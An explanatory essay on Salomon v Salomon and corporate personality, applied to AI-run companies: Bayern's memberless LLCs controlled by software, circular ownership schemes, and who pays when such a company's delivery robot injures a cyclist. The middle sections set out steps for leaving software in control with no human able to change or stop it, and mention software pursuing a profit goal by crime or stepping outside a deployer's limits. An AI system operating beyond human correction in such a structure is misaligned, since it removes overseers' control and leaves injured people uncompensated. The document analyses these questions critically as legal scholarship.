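# Salomon v Salomon and companies run by AI: who answers when a company has no human behind it

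## What did the House of Lords decide in Salomon v Salomon?

Salomon v A Salomon and Co Ltd is the best-known English authority for the rule that a company is a legal person distinct from its owners. Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, had turned his business into a company and kept nearly all the shares. The company failed within about a year. On 16 November 1896, the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held unanimously that Salomon did not have to pay the company's debts. Some accounts wrongly date the decision to 1897, the year of the law report by which lawyers cite the case.

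The ruling now bears on AI-run companies, which nobody had in mind in 1896. In an AI-run company, an AI system makes the decisions, whether or not humans own the company. If such a company injures someone and cannot pay, the injured person will look for a human to sue, and the rule in Salomon's case may block that claim.

### Separate legal personality and limited liability

Under the rule of separate legal personality, a company owns property, owes debts, and can sue and be sued separately from its owners. Lawyers call the owners members, or shareholders if the company has shares. Under a different rule, limited liability, members can lose what they put into the company but need not pay its remaining debts.

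A company can be a separate legal person without its members having limited liability, though people often confuse the two. Parliament opened company registration to the public in 1844, but members of registered companies had unlimited liability until 1855, according to Lipton's *The Mythology of Salomon's Case*. An Act of 1856 then offered limited liability to any company with seven members, with no minimum capital. Even under the Companies Act 1862, which governed Salomon's company, the founders could choose to register with or without limited liability. A company without it would still own its factory and owe its own debts, but its members would have to make up any shortfall. When the City of Glasgow Bank, which had unlimited liability, collapsed in 1878, its shareholders had to pay £2,750 for every £100 share they held.

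Salomon needed both rules. Separate legal personality meant that the debts belonged to the company, not to him. Limited liability meant that he did not have to add money to the company's funds, because he had already paid for his shares in full.

### The boot business and its failure

The speeches in the House of Lords' *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd* give the facts. Salomon had made boots for over thirty years, starting with little or no capital, and by July 1892 he was wealthy. Four of his sons were his employees and wanted a share in the business, and he testified that they "troubled me all the while."

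The 1862 Act required at least seven members. Salomon, his wife, a daughter and four sons signed for one share each, and the company came into existence when it was registered on 28 July 1892. It then bought the business for a little over £39,000, a figure that Lord Macnaghten, one of the six judges, attributed to "the sanguine expectations of a fond owner". Salomon received about £1,000 in cash, £10,000 in debentures and 20,000 more shares of £1 each, and most of the balance paid off the old business's debts. He then held 20,001 shares, and his family held six.

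A debenture is a document that records a company's debt, usually secured by a charge on the company's assets. Salomon's debentures carried a floating charge. The Privy Council explained in *Agnew and Kevin James Bearsley v. The Commissioner of Inland Revenue* (2001) that such a charge can cover everything a company has from time to time, while leaving the company free to trade with those assets until the lender steps in. The lender is then paid from them ahead of unsecured creditors, such as suppliers who delivered goods on credit. Salomon was therefore both the company's controlling owner and its first-ranking lender.

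Trade soon turned bad. Workers struck, public bodies split up the contracts that had earned Salomon most of his profit, and unsaleable stock filled the warehouses. Salomon and his wife lent the company money. He also gave up his debentures so that the company could reissue them to Edmund Broderip, who lent him £5,000 at 8 per cent interest. Salomon immediately lent that money to the company. When the company failed to pay Broderip's interest, Broderip sued in September 1893 to enforce his security. The company went into liquidation, the process in which a liquidator gathers an insolvent company's assets and pays its creditors in the order set by law.

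### Who got the money

The assets brought in enough to repay Broderip with interest and leave about £1,055. Salomon claimed that sum because the debentures secured £10,000 and Broderip's loan accounted for only part of that amount. The company owed its unsecured creditors £7,733 8s 3d.

The liquidator first tried to undo the sale of the business as a fraud. That claim failed at trial because every member of the company had known and agreed to the terms. The trial judge, Vaughan Williams J, then suggested a different claim, that Salomon should indemnify (reimburse) the company for all its unsecured debts. He ordered Salomon to do so and gave the company a lien, a right to hold back any debenture money due to Salomon until he had paid. The Court of Appeal upheld the order, and the House of Lords reversed it.

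| | Lower courts | House of Lords |
|---|---|---|
| Broderip | Loan and interest in full | Loan and interest in full |
| The remaining £1,055 | Goes to the unsecured creditors | Goes to Salomon |
| Salomon's other money | He owes about £6,678 more | He owes nothing |
| Unsecured creditors | £7,733 8s 3d, if Salomon can pay | Nothing |

Even if the creditors' victory in the lower courts had stood, they might have collected little beyond the £1,055, about 14 per cent of what the company owed them, because Salomon was suing as a pauper by the time of the final appeal.

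The debentures and limited liability each contributed to the unsecured creditors' losses. If the courts had only cancelled Salomon's debentures, these creditors would have gained £1,055 at most. They could not recover the other £6,678 from Salomon because his liability was limited.

### Agent, trustee or scheme

Vaughan Williams J regarded the six relatives as nominees, people who hold shares in name while someone else makes the decisions. In his view the company was only Salomon's agent, and a principal must reimburse an agent for debts taken on for the principal. Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, found this contradictory. There was no agent if the company did not exist in law, and if it did exist, the business belonged to the company, so Salomon had no business for an agent to carry on.

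Macnaghten reasoned that, under the Act, the members became a corporation with full powers as soon as the company was registered. "The company attains maturity on its birth," he said, and he could not understand how it might later lose its individuality because one person took most of the shares. Even if the business stayed the same, with the same managers and the same people taking the profits, the company was not the members' agent or trustee.

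The Court of Appeal had preferred to compare the company to a trustee holding property for Salomon, and concluded that Salomon, as the beneficiary, had to cover the trustee's debts. But nobody had declared a trust, and a court needs some principle of fairness before it will imply one. Lord Davey asked the company's barristers what that principle was and "got no answer".

Both labels reflected a wider objection that the arrangement was a scheme contrary to the true intent of the Act. Lopes LJ, in the Court of Appeal, thought Parliament had meant seven independent members with "a mind and a will of their own", not one trader with six puppets. This was the creditors' best argument. Two of the Law Lords, Herschell and Davey, partly agreed, accepting that Parliament might never have contemplated a company like Salomon's.

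Halsbury held that judges must find Parliament's intention in the words it enacted: "The sole guide must be the statute itself." The Act required seven members with at least one share each. It did not require them to hold more than that, or to be unrelated or independent of one another. He also asked whether the supposed prohibition would cover a company in which two or three members had no real interest of their own, or only one in which six had none. He refused to accept that this was a matter of degree, because people ought to be able to know what Parliament has prohibited.

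Lord Watson pointed out a problem with the creditors' case. If Salomon had formed the company contrary to the Act, there was no company, and so no liquidation and no liquidator to bring the claim. The creditors would then have had to sue all seven family members as ordinary traders with unlimited liability. Lord Herschell considered the consequences for other businesses. Many banks and industrial firms of high standing had recently converted from partnerships into companies precisely to limit the partners' liability, and he could see no solid distinction between them and Salomon.

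Salomon's motives therefore did not matter. Halsbury called the motives of a company's founders "absolutely irrelevant" to its rights and liabilities, and Macnaghten asked what was wrong with making full use of the Act's advantages. But Halsbury accepted that a court could look behind a certificate of incorporation if the founders had deceived the registrar about meeting the Act's conditions. Watson was willing to assume that members could become personally liable if they used lawful steps to defraud others. Neither found any fraud by Salomon.

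### The seven living persons

Early in his speech, Halsbury remarked that "seven actual living persons" held shares in the company and that nobody had doubted it. His point was that the company had the seven members the Act required, so it met the first condition for a valid company, and nobody could afterwards deny that the six relatives were shareholders. Read on its own, the phrase might suggest that a company must have living humans behind it, but his argument was narrower. He then turned to the size of the relatives' holdings, which the Act did not address.

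The House of Lords did not decide whether a company could exist without human members, and no party had argued the point. The word "living" did not reflect a requirement in the Act. Lipton notes that the 1862 Act implicitly allowed one company to hold shares in another, since its model rules included voting forms for corporate shareholders.

### What the creditors could have known

The judges dealt briefly with whether the result was fair to the creditors. The company's registers showed who held the shares and which debentures it had issued. Macnaghten said the creditors "had full notice that they were no longer dealing with an individual" and had only themselves to blame. Watson thought the Act put a duty on them to inquire, although he accepted that in practice creditors never look at the register of debentures. Herschell added that nobody has to trust a limited company.

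This reasoning suits a leather merchant, who can ask for cash or refuse the order, but not an involuntary creditor, someone a company owes money although they never chose to deal with it. An accident victim, for example, has no reason to check the company's share register beforehand. The argument before the Lords did not address such creditors, and Lipton argues that neither the courts nor the companies legislation of the time contemplated that later judges would use the case against people whom companies had injured.

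Lipton also thinks the decision was less novel than its reputation suggests. In 1846 a court had already let a corporation with some foreign members register as the owner of a British ship, although foreigners could not own one, because the owner was the corporation and not its members. Commentators in the 1890s took the Salomon litigation to be about whether one trader could use the company form, and wrote little about legal personality. Still, the result was not certain in advance. All four judges in the lower courts had decided the other way, and a note in the *Law Quarterly Review* soon afterwards described the decision as one that would have been impossible twenty or thirty years before. The Lords had the better reading of the Act's wording, and it spared later judges from having to sort real members from dummies in each company. Halsbury expressly declined to consider whether Parliament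 had treated creditors well.

### Kahn-Freund's criticism and the 1897 Act

Otto Kahn-Freund, a former Berlin labour judge who taught at the London School of Economics, took up that question in 1944 and called the decision "calamitous". The blog post *Professor Sir Otto Kahn-Freund QC FBA* (2010) quotes his main charge, that the courts had failed to give business creditors the protection that "should be the corollary of the privilege of limited liability". He argued that a trader could use the "metaphysical separation" between himself and his one-man company to defraud his creditors. According to Lipton, he also complained that nobody could be sure when a court would pierce the veil by disregarding a company's separate legal personality and holding the people behind it liable.

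Macnaghten himself was uneasy about the debentures. He said that when a company fails, the lenders who hold its debentures usually take all that is left, which he called "a great scandal". He would have given ordinary trade creditors priority for recent debts. Within a year Parliament did change the order of payment, but it helped other creditors. An Act of 1888 already gave certain debts priority when a company was wound up, including up to a year's local rates and taxes, up to £50 of a clerk's pay and up to £25 of a labourer's. But the holder of a floating charge could still take all the company's assets before those debts were paid. The Preferential Payments in Bankruptcy Amendment Act 1897 put those debts ahead of the floating charge.

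The campaign for this Act came from the textile workers of Lancashire, although accounts of Salomon's case often present the Act as Parliament's reply to the case, and the timing fits. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, records that in February 1897 the Commons heard about some 24 women reelers, earning on average less than 16 shillings a week, whose wages went to a receiver collecting for debenture holders. It also records that Halsbury gave the Government's approval in a single sentence when the bill reached the Lords in April.

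If the Act had been in force in 1893, any wages, rates and taxes within its limits that Salomon's company still owed would have ranked ahead of both Broderip and Salomon. The trade suppliers would have gained nothing. Parliament did not adopt Macnaghten's proposal for them. Instead, from 1900 it required companies to register their floating charges, a remedy that the Privy Council described as "more theoretical than real" for trade creditors. Neither reform changed separate legal personality or limited liability, so Salomon would still have owed the company's creditors nothing under either one.

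## Can a company exist with no human members and be run by software?

Salomon's company had seven members because the Act of 1862 required seven. Shawn Bayern, a software developer and law professor at Florida State University, argues that an American limited liability company (LLC), whose internal rules are largely a matter of contract, can have none. He says a person can form an LLC, hand its decisions to a computer program and leave, and the company would still be a separate legal person. An LLC that continues after its last member has left is called a zero-member LLC, or memberless entity.

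### Software with its own money

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Bayern pointed out that banks must identify their customers, but anyone with the right cryptographic key can spend bitcoins. A program that stored backup copies of people's files could therefore charge for the service and pay for its own storage without acting on anyone's behalf. A network of vending machines could pay people to refill it. Bayern called such software "independently wealthy".

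The program would still not be a legal person, so it would need a company to own property for it. In 1986 the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that bought back all its own shares and so had no owner. Bayern thought LLC statutes offered an easier route.

Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) starts from the premise that "agreements are isomorphic with algorithms". An enforceable agreement can give legal effect to whatever state a process is in, as long as others can verify that state. An ordinary lease already does this when it ties the rent to a price index. The rent changes with the index, although neither party chooses the new figure. An operating agreement, the contract that sets an LLC's internal rules, could similarly tie all the company's decisions to a program's output. If the program outputs an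 instruction to buy a warehouse, the agreement makes buying it the company's decision.

The LLC is the legal person, and the software itself gains no rights. American agency law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, and Bayern's argument does not depend on changing that. The program does not have to be intelligent. A simple program that brokers online storage would do, provided it had some way to respond to lawsuits, since a company that ignores a claim can lose by default. Bayern suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer with power only to defend the company.

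### The four steps

Each state has its own LLC statute, but more than twenty states base theirs on the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2014), according to Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019). The commission drafted this model law in 2006 and last amended it in 2013.

The founder first forms an ordinary LLC with himself as its only member. The uniform act requires a short certificate with details such as the company's name, its address and an agent to receive legal papers. Everyone now accepts that an LLC can have a single member, though American lawyers once thought the one-person company exploited a loophole.

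He then adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC acts "as determined by an autonomous system". The uniform act lets the members decide by agreement what the company does and how. Lauren Scholz, a colleague of Bayern's, has suggested that a contract deferring to software may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that the drafter can make this one as precise as necessary.

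Next, the founder transfers the equipment that runs the program and any intellectual property in the program to the LLC. This is uncontroversial, because LLCs can own both.

Finally, the founder withdraws. If he stayed as sole member, he could by default rewrite the agreement at any time and take the profits. But his departure leaves the company with no members, and the argument then depends on a clause in the uniform act, under which an LLC dissolves upon "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members".

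Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this 90-day clause. The act's list of rules that no agreement may change includes a court's power to dissolve an LLC for fraud or oppression when a member asks, but not the 90-day clause. In 2014 Bayern acknowledged that "perhaps this is an oversight". The official comment on the 2013 version makes that less likely, because it describes the grounds for dissolution as default rules, except for dissolution by a court or by the state. The comment does not specify how far an agreement may depart from those defaults. Extending the 90 days to a year clearly changes a default, but a judge might see a clause that lets the company exist without members for ever as more than a change to a default.

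The wording also varies between states. In Maryland, the 90-day rule applies "unless otherwise agreed", according to the text on FindLaw, which supports Bayern's argument. New York's statute, on the State Senate website, gives the last member's legal representative 180 days, or "such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement", to agree to continue the company and admit a new member. An agreement could set a very long period, but the wording implies that somebody will eventually join. Virginia has no default time limit, according to Bayern, and lets people form an LLC with no members at the start.

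Only one American state would need to allow companies with no human members, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal governance. A founder could form the company in that state and do business elsewhere.

### Companies that own each other

If the courts of every state required an LLC to have a member, the founder could form two LLCs, A and B, and give each an operating agreement that defers to the software. He would make A a member of B and B a member of A, then withdraw from both. Each company would still have one member, so the 90 days would never start. Corporation statutes such as Delaware's stop corporations from voting shares held in this circular way. Typical LLC statutes contain no such rule, and the scheme does not need either company to vote.

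Another fallback is to keep human members but leave them powerless. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum each to become members. The operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new decision or amendment, and 20 have already accepted a further payment to vote no. Four supporters of the project would work just as well if the agreement let them interfere with the program only by unanimous vote. Like Salomon's wife and children, these people would be members but would not make the decisions.

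### Would a court accept it?

Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic on the statutes, argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that an LLC "ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". He relies on New York's definition of an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". He adds that the statutes have either members or managers run the company, which implies that it must have one or the other.

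Bayern answered him in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). New York's definition of an LLC applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute allows an LLC to survive for a time with no members, so it must still be an LLC after the last one leaves. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so a company with neither members nor managers still counts as member-managed. Lawyers also form "shelf LLCs", which are set up without members and held for a buyer, and the drafters of the uniform act deliberately provided for them.

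These replies refute the claim that a memberless LLC is a contradiction in terms. They give weaker support to the idea that an LLC could stay memberless indefinitely, because a shelf company is meant to have an owner eventually and New York's 180-day period is for finding one. Bayern concedes that a shelf company differs from a company run by software, but says most of Scherer's technical arguments would rule out both. He also notes that a dissolved LLC continues to exist while its affairs are wound up, which can take years, and that a program could do this work. But the LLC would still end when the work was finished, so it would not be the perpetual company he set out to create.

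Scherer also predicts that courts would reject the arrangement as absurd, whatever the statutes say. Bayern takes this objection more seriously than the argument from definitions, and asks how such a case would reach a judge. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover who controls the LLC. They would have no obvious legal claim. Cancelling the sale might return the house to a seller who has already been paid in full. An online service could have completed millions of transactions by then. If the company had harmed someone, Bayern says, the court should address the harm rather than the number of members.

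No court appears to have ruled on an LLC that its founder deliberately left without members. The closest decisions concern families. The blog post *Alabama Supreme Court Addresses the Consequence of the Death* (2014) describes an LLC whose only member died. His son ran it for about ten years and shared its distributions equally with his three sisters. After they fell out, the Alabama Supreme Court held that the LLC had dissolved when the father died, because the heirs had never agreed in writing to continue it.

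The Iowa Court of Appeals reached a similar result in 2019, as Tovar explains in *Court Rules Farm LLC Dissolved After Father's Death*. A son kept managing the family's farm company but never signed the document that would have made him a member, so the company dissolved 90 days after his father died. According to Farrell Fritz's *Trouble Down on the Farm*, the operating agreement had left the default rules unchanged. The court therefore did not need to decide whether an agreement could override them.

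Both rulings count against Bayern's suggestion that judges will hesitate once a company has been trading for a while. They do not address his reading of the 90-day clause, and they partly support his point about who would sue. In each case, heirs with a financial stake in the company brought the challenge. A founder who withdrew and left nobody with such a stake would remove the most likely challengers, although the state could still seek to dissolve the company.

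### Why anyone would create one

Bayern expects some people to want these companies for ordinary reasons. Vending machines with no owner to pay could sell more cheaply. A charity could award grants to anyone who produced a mathematical proof that software could verify, with no committee to lobby. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, gives the example of a wealthy founder who wants to preserve a digital archive for ever and does not trust future trustees to do it. Bayern's *Autonomous Organizations* (2021) develops the argument at book length. In its description of the book, the American Law Institute presents such bodies as useful and "not as scary as it might sound at first".

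The examples are plausible, but most do not require a company without members. A charity, for instance, can already bind its trustees to a formula. The zero-member LLC adds protection against people who might later change their minds, but that protection also makes a badly designed one hard to correct.

Bayern argues that legislators and courts would struggle to prevent zero-member LLCs anyway. Operating agreements are private, so an outsider would have to discover the arrangement and then prove it. The people behind it could rewrite the agreement when challenged, or name a false member. Being able to name a false member shows only that people can get away with breaking the law, not that the law permits zero-member LLCs, but it does affect how well a ban would work.

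The same secrecy makes it hard to know whether an AI system runs a zero-member LLC anywhere as of late 2026. The public certificate of such a company could look like any other LLC's. Bayern's examples in the 2014 and 2019 essays are hypothetical.

### Countries that require a human director

The Swiss company lawyer Daniel Häusermann examined whether Bayern's idea would work under Swiss law in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* (2016). He, Bayern and colleagues later set out the obstacles in a joint article. Every Swiss private-law entity must have a supreme governing body made up of humans. A Swiss company may not own all its own shares, even through a subsidiary, which rules out circular ownership. A foundation has no members, but it needs human trustees and is under permanent government supervision. A human director could leave every decision to software, but a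 court might treat this as unlawful delegation and hold the director liable for the program's decisions.

Bayern's 2019 essay defends his reading of American statutes and does not reply to Häusermann. The Swiss rules show how much that reading depends on a feature of American LLCs, though they do not refute it. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* explains that even in the United States, corporations must have human managers, while other firms may have legal persons in that role.

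German lawyers have debated the company with no members, the *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, since 1915. Most accept that one can exist, but only temporarily, until it dissolves. A central objection is that it has no body that can make decisions, and Bayern and colleagues observe that software could make them. German law still requires a human director.

In English law, the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person, meaning a human being. In 2015 Parliament passed a law to bar companies from serving as directors, with some exceptions, but it had not taken effect when Bayern and colleagues wrote in 2017. Requiring a human director does not ensure that the human decides anything, because a nominee could approve whatever the software proposed.

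The English limited liability partnership (LLP) offers more room for control by software because it needs two members but no directors, and both members can be companies. They could agree that the LLP will act on a program's outputs, although any English company among them would need a human director. If both members withdrew at the same time, no rule would end the LLP automatically. But a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and since nobody would be left to authenticate its accounts, the registrar could eventually strike it off.

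### Wyoming's alternative

Several American states have changed their business law to accommodate companies that operate entirely through code, as Reyes notes in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (2021). Wyoming's statute for algorithmically managed LLCs covers decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which usually run their rules as software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) says that a DAO may be an LLC if its founding document identifies it as a DAO.

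A DAO is normally a group of people with a common aim, whereas Bayern's LLC has no members once its founder leaves. The school's clinic has explored whether an AI could be a DAO's managing member or hold a membership interest. Either would require the law to recognise the AI as capable of being a member, which Bayern's technique does not need. The laws against AI personhood in Idaho and Utah, which *Legal Personhood of Potential People* discusses, would not clearly prevent the technique either, because the legal person would be the LLC rather than the software.

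### Bayern and the Law Lords

Bayern reads LLC statutes much as the Lords read the Act of 1862, looking for a prohibition in the text and declining to add one. Bayern and colleagues draw on Salomon's case, saying that the English courts accepted the one-person company "without any apparent difficulty". That understates the difficulty, since Salomon lost in the lower courts, but the Lords did finally accept a use of the company form that Parliament may not have foreseen.

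The comparison is weakest for the zero-member LLC. Salomon had complied with his Act's rule on membership. Under the uniform act, a company with no members must dissolve by default, and Bayern needs a private contract to override that rule. He relies on the fact that the dissolution clause is not on a list of mandatory rules, which is less direct permission than the Lords had in Salomon's case.

Bayern also gives consequences more weight than Halsbury did. He says he "would be happy to avoid a literal interpretation" of the LLC statutes if it led to bad results. Evidence of serious harm could therefore defeat his reading, and critics can fairly object on that ground. Lynn LoPucki, for example, has warned that human survival may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises.

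The two LLCs that own each other are closer to Salomon's company. Each has the one member that a strict statute might require. A creditor could object that this member is only a puppet, but the Lords rejected that objection in Salomon. Salomon's relatives, though, were people, and the creditors could have sued them if the company had been invalid. A creditor who looked for a person behind LLC A would find only LLC B, whose only member is LLC A.

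## Would the company shield the people behind the AI?

Suppose an AI-run company with £50,000 in assets and no insurance operates delivery robots in an English city. One of its robots turns across the path of a cyclist, who suffers injuries that a court values at £5 million. She has never dealt with the company. Its founder paid an engineering firm, the deployer, to adapt an AI model to the robots. A larger firm, the developer, made the model.

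Who pays depends partly on who owns the company. In one version of the story, the company is English and the founder still holds all the shares. In the other, it is an American zero-member LLC whose founder withdrew a year before the accident.

### The claim against the company

The cyclist can sue the company in both versions, because it is a legal person even if nobody owns it. She still has to prove a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence, and the rules for attributing torts to companies were developed with human employees in mind. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, finds that most of these rules adapt well enough to AI. Those that depend on one identifiable person's fault, or on somebody's knowledge or intent, are harder to apply. Negligence should therefore be easier for her to prove than fraud. To show negligence, she can point to how the company ran its fleet,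 for example without a way to stop a robot remotely.

If she wins, the company's £50,000 will cover at most 1 per cent of her loss. If the founder had lent the company money on a floating charge, as Salomon did, much of the £50,000 could go to the founder first. Pearson's August 2026 essay, *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, describes such a company as a shell that is "formally owned and traceable" but "provides no true defendant".

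### What limited liability never blocked

Limited liability stops the cyclist from suing the founder merely for owning the company, but not from suing over the founder's own conduct. In the UK Supreme Court's *Prest v. Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), Lord Sumption noted that the person who controls a company may be liable alongside it for something he did as its agent or as a joint actor. Holding him liable on that basis does not pierce the corporate veil.

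Suppose the founder had seen footage of the robots running red lights and kept them on the road to meet orders. To hold the founder personally liable, the cyclist would have to show that the founder owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would, and so caused her injuries. Owning the shares would not prove any of this. A founder who bought a reputable system, tested it properly and hired competent people to watch it might not be liable to her, even after taking all the profits.

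She could make the same kind of claim against the human director that every English company must have. A nominee who approved whatever the software proposed might well have been careless, but may have little money. The Insolvency Act 1986 lets a court order directors to contribute to a company's debts if they kept it trading when they should have known that it could not avoid insolvency. That rule fits a slow decline better than a single accident that suddenly ruins a solvent company.

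In the LLC version, the founder remains liable for carelessness before leaving. If the founder put untested robots on the road, the cyclist can sue over that decision. It is harder to blame the founder for a fault that appeared six months after the withdrawal, when the founder could no longer correct it. The cyclist's best argument would then be that the founder was negligent in leaving dangerous machines with nobody able to switch them off.

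*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) lists avoiding liability among the reasons people might create such companies. A founder could give the software a general goal, such as maximising profit, and let it choose the means. If the software then arranged a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended it, and might have to settle for a lesser charge of recklessly launching the software. The cyclist needs to prove only that the founder should have foreseen this kind of harm, not that the founder intended it. Foreseeability is easy to prove for a collision but could be difficult to prove for, say, an unusual form of market manipulation.

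### The deployer and the developer

Neither the engineering firm nor the AI developer is a member of the company, so limited liability does not protect them. They may be the only defendants with £5 million. The cyclist's difficulty is proving that they did something wrong.

In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects that American courts will not hold AI makers strictly liable (liable without fault) if the courts see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show negligence in how a firm tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that they could do this without explaining how the model works internally. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial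 Intelligence*, wants courts to develop a similar idea by borrowing a product liability doctrine that treats some malfunctions as evidence of negligence.

The two firms would probably blame each other. The developer might argue that it never meant a general model to steer vehicles, and the deployer might argue that it had set limits the model did not stay within. If the model was open-source, so that anyone could download and alter it, the court would find it even harder to divide responsibility. An EU directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim for harm from defective commercial software, but it would not help with an accident in England.

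A zero-member LLC leaves these claims intact, so its victims would still have someone to sue. But if the deployer and developer took reasonable care, and only the company's own negligence could be proved, the cyclist would bear £4.95 million of the loss herself.

### Why the cyclist is unlike Salomon's suppliers

Macnaghten said Salomon's creditors had only themselves to blame, but that does not apply to the cyclist, who is an involuntary creditor. A supplier can charge more for credit or ask the owner for a personal guarantee, whereas she received nothing in return for bearing the risk.

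In their 1991 paper *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, law professors at Yale and Harvard, based a proposal on this difference. They would keep limited liability against creditors who chose to deal with the company. For torts, they would make shareholders pay whatever the company could not, each in proportion to their holding.

Their main argument is that owners will spend too little on safety. Suppose the robots have a one in 200 chance each year of causing a £5 million accident, and a better sensor costing £10,000 a year would prevent it. The expected harm is £25,000 a year, so the sensor is worth buying. But the owner can lose only the company's £50,000, an expected loss of £250 a year, so the owner saves money by not buying the sensor. Some businesses can make a profit for their owners this way while doing more harm than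 good overall, and too many people will start them.

Borrowing makes the problem worse, since secured lenders get paid before accident victims. Closing a company before slow-developing harm is discovered also makes it worse. Hansmann and Kraakman also cite a study by Ringleb and Wiggins, which found that small firms grew in number unusually fast in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980. They take this as a sign that businesses were splitting up to escape claims.

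One objection to unlimited liability is that it would deter people from starting small businesses. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that owners would buy more insurance, since most businesses already buy some. Some small companies would close because adequate insurance would be too expensive. They see this as an advantage, because the victims of those companies had been subsidising them.

The more damaging replies were about enforcement. Hansmann and Kraakman answered two critics in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*. Janet Cooper Alexander had examined the court procedure their rule would need, and Joseph Grundfest had examined how investors would react. A claim against a large public company might require thousands of lawsuits against scattered shareholders. Grundfest also pointed out that shares in risky companies could move to investors in countries whose courts would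 not enforce the rule.

These problems are serious for an oil company with a million shareholders, but much less serious for the robot company, whose one owner would owe the whole £4.95 million. The owner might still be bankrupt, or might have sold the shares to someone with no assets, a risk Hansmann and Kraakman accept. Their rule has a bigger gap in the LLC version, which has no shareholders to pay.

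LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, would close part of that gap by making the people who control a company liable for its torts, even if they own no shares. Liability would fall on whoever was in control when the wrongful act occurred, rather than when the harm did. A founder who released unsafe robots and then left would therefore be liable, but nobody would be if the wrongful act was a decision the software made a year later.

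### Piercing the veil in England

If the cyclist cannot prove that the founder was negligent, she could ask the court to pierce the veil and make the founder pay the company's debt. English judges very rarely agree.

The leading case in which a court refused to look behind a company is *Adams v Cape Industries*, reported in 1990. People injured by asbestos in the United States had an American judgment against Cape, the English parent of a mining group, and tried to enforce it in England. They argued that Cape had been present in the United States through its subsidiary. The Court of Appeal refused to treat the parent and subsidiary as one company. It held that a court cannot set Salomon's case aside "merely because it considers that justice so requires", and that only a deliberately dishonest use of the company would justify doing so.

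In *Chandler v Cape* (2011), a later claimant against Cape won without piercing the corporate veil. The High Court held that the parent company had itself owed a duty of care to him, as an employee of its subsidiary, and had failed to meet it. The cyclist would do better to bring the same kind of claim, arguing that the people behind the AI owed a duty of care directly and breached it.

*Prest v Petrodel* was a divorce case about houses that belonged to the husband's companies. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013) reports that the wife succeeded because the companies held seven properties on trust for him. The court therefore did not need to pierce the corporate veil, but Lord Sumption still sorted the earlier cases on piercing it into two groups.

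Lord Sumption distinguished concealment from evasion, and thought that only evasion justified piercing the veil, which means disregarding a company's separate legal personality. In concealment, a company hides who really did something, and the court can identify them without piercing the veil. In evasion, a person already has a legal duty and uses a company to defeat it. Lord Sumption's best-known example is Mr Horne, who had promised not to compete with his former employer and then did so through a company named after his wife. In 1933 the Court of Appeal ordered both him and the company to stop. Lord Clarke cautioned that counsel had not argued the distinction between concealment and evasion.

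Neither principle is likely to make an honest owner of the robot company liable. The founder owed the cyclist nothing before the accident, so the founder was not using the company to escape an existing duty to her. Limiting liability for future accidents is an ordinary use of a company. Evasion would become relevant if a court found the founder personally negligent and the founder then moved a house into another company to keep it from the cyclist. Concealment would help her if the registered shareholder was a nominee and she needed to show who really gave the orders, but she would still have to prove that this person had wronged her.

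The LLC version is harder still. In a summary that Sumption quotes, Mr Justice Munby required the wrongdoer both to control the company and to misuse it, and a founder who has really left no longer controls it. But the court could ask whether the founder really left. If the founder still sends the software instructions or collects the profits, the concealment principle would let the court look behind the company and find this out.

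### Piercing the veil in the United States

American courts pierce the veil more readily, but the rules differ from state to state. Judges commonly ask whether the owner dominated the company, whether it was undercapitalised, and whether someone used it for fraud or a similar wrong. Douglas Barnard and Peter Oh, writing on Columbia Law School's blog in April 2026, complained that the remedy "lacks coherence and consistency" and that no one knows when a court might grant it.

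The cases on accident victims support them. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), the owner of a New York taxi fleet had split it among several corporations, with $10,000 of insurance on each cab. One of the cabs hit a pedestrian, whose losses were much greater than that. The state's highest court held that the corporation's having too little money was not enough reason to pierce the veil. California's Supreme Court had been more generous to victims in *Minton v Cavaney* (1961), after a girl drowned in a swimming pool run by a corporation with almost no capital. It accepted that owners could be liable if they underfunded a business and took an active part in running it. In 1992 a federal appeals court applying Virginia law held that preventing unfairness was not enough reason to pierce the veil.

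The robot company looks undercapitalised, since it put heavy machines on public roads with £50,000 and no insurance. In *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, Millon argues that owners act opportunistically if their business is likely to injure people and they provide neither insurance nor reserves to compensate the victims. He would therefore deny the founder protection.

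Control is less straightforward. A founder could argue in a Californian court that the AI made every decision and the owner took no active part. Accepting that argument would reward owners for paying less attention, and a court might reject it because a sole owner can normally replace the software at any time. But what the owner did matters under the test in *Minton*, and an owner has less to do when an AI runs the company.

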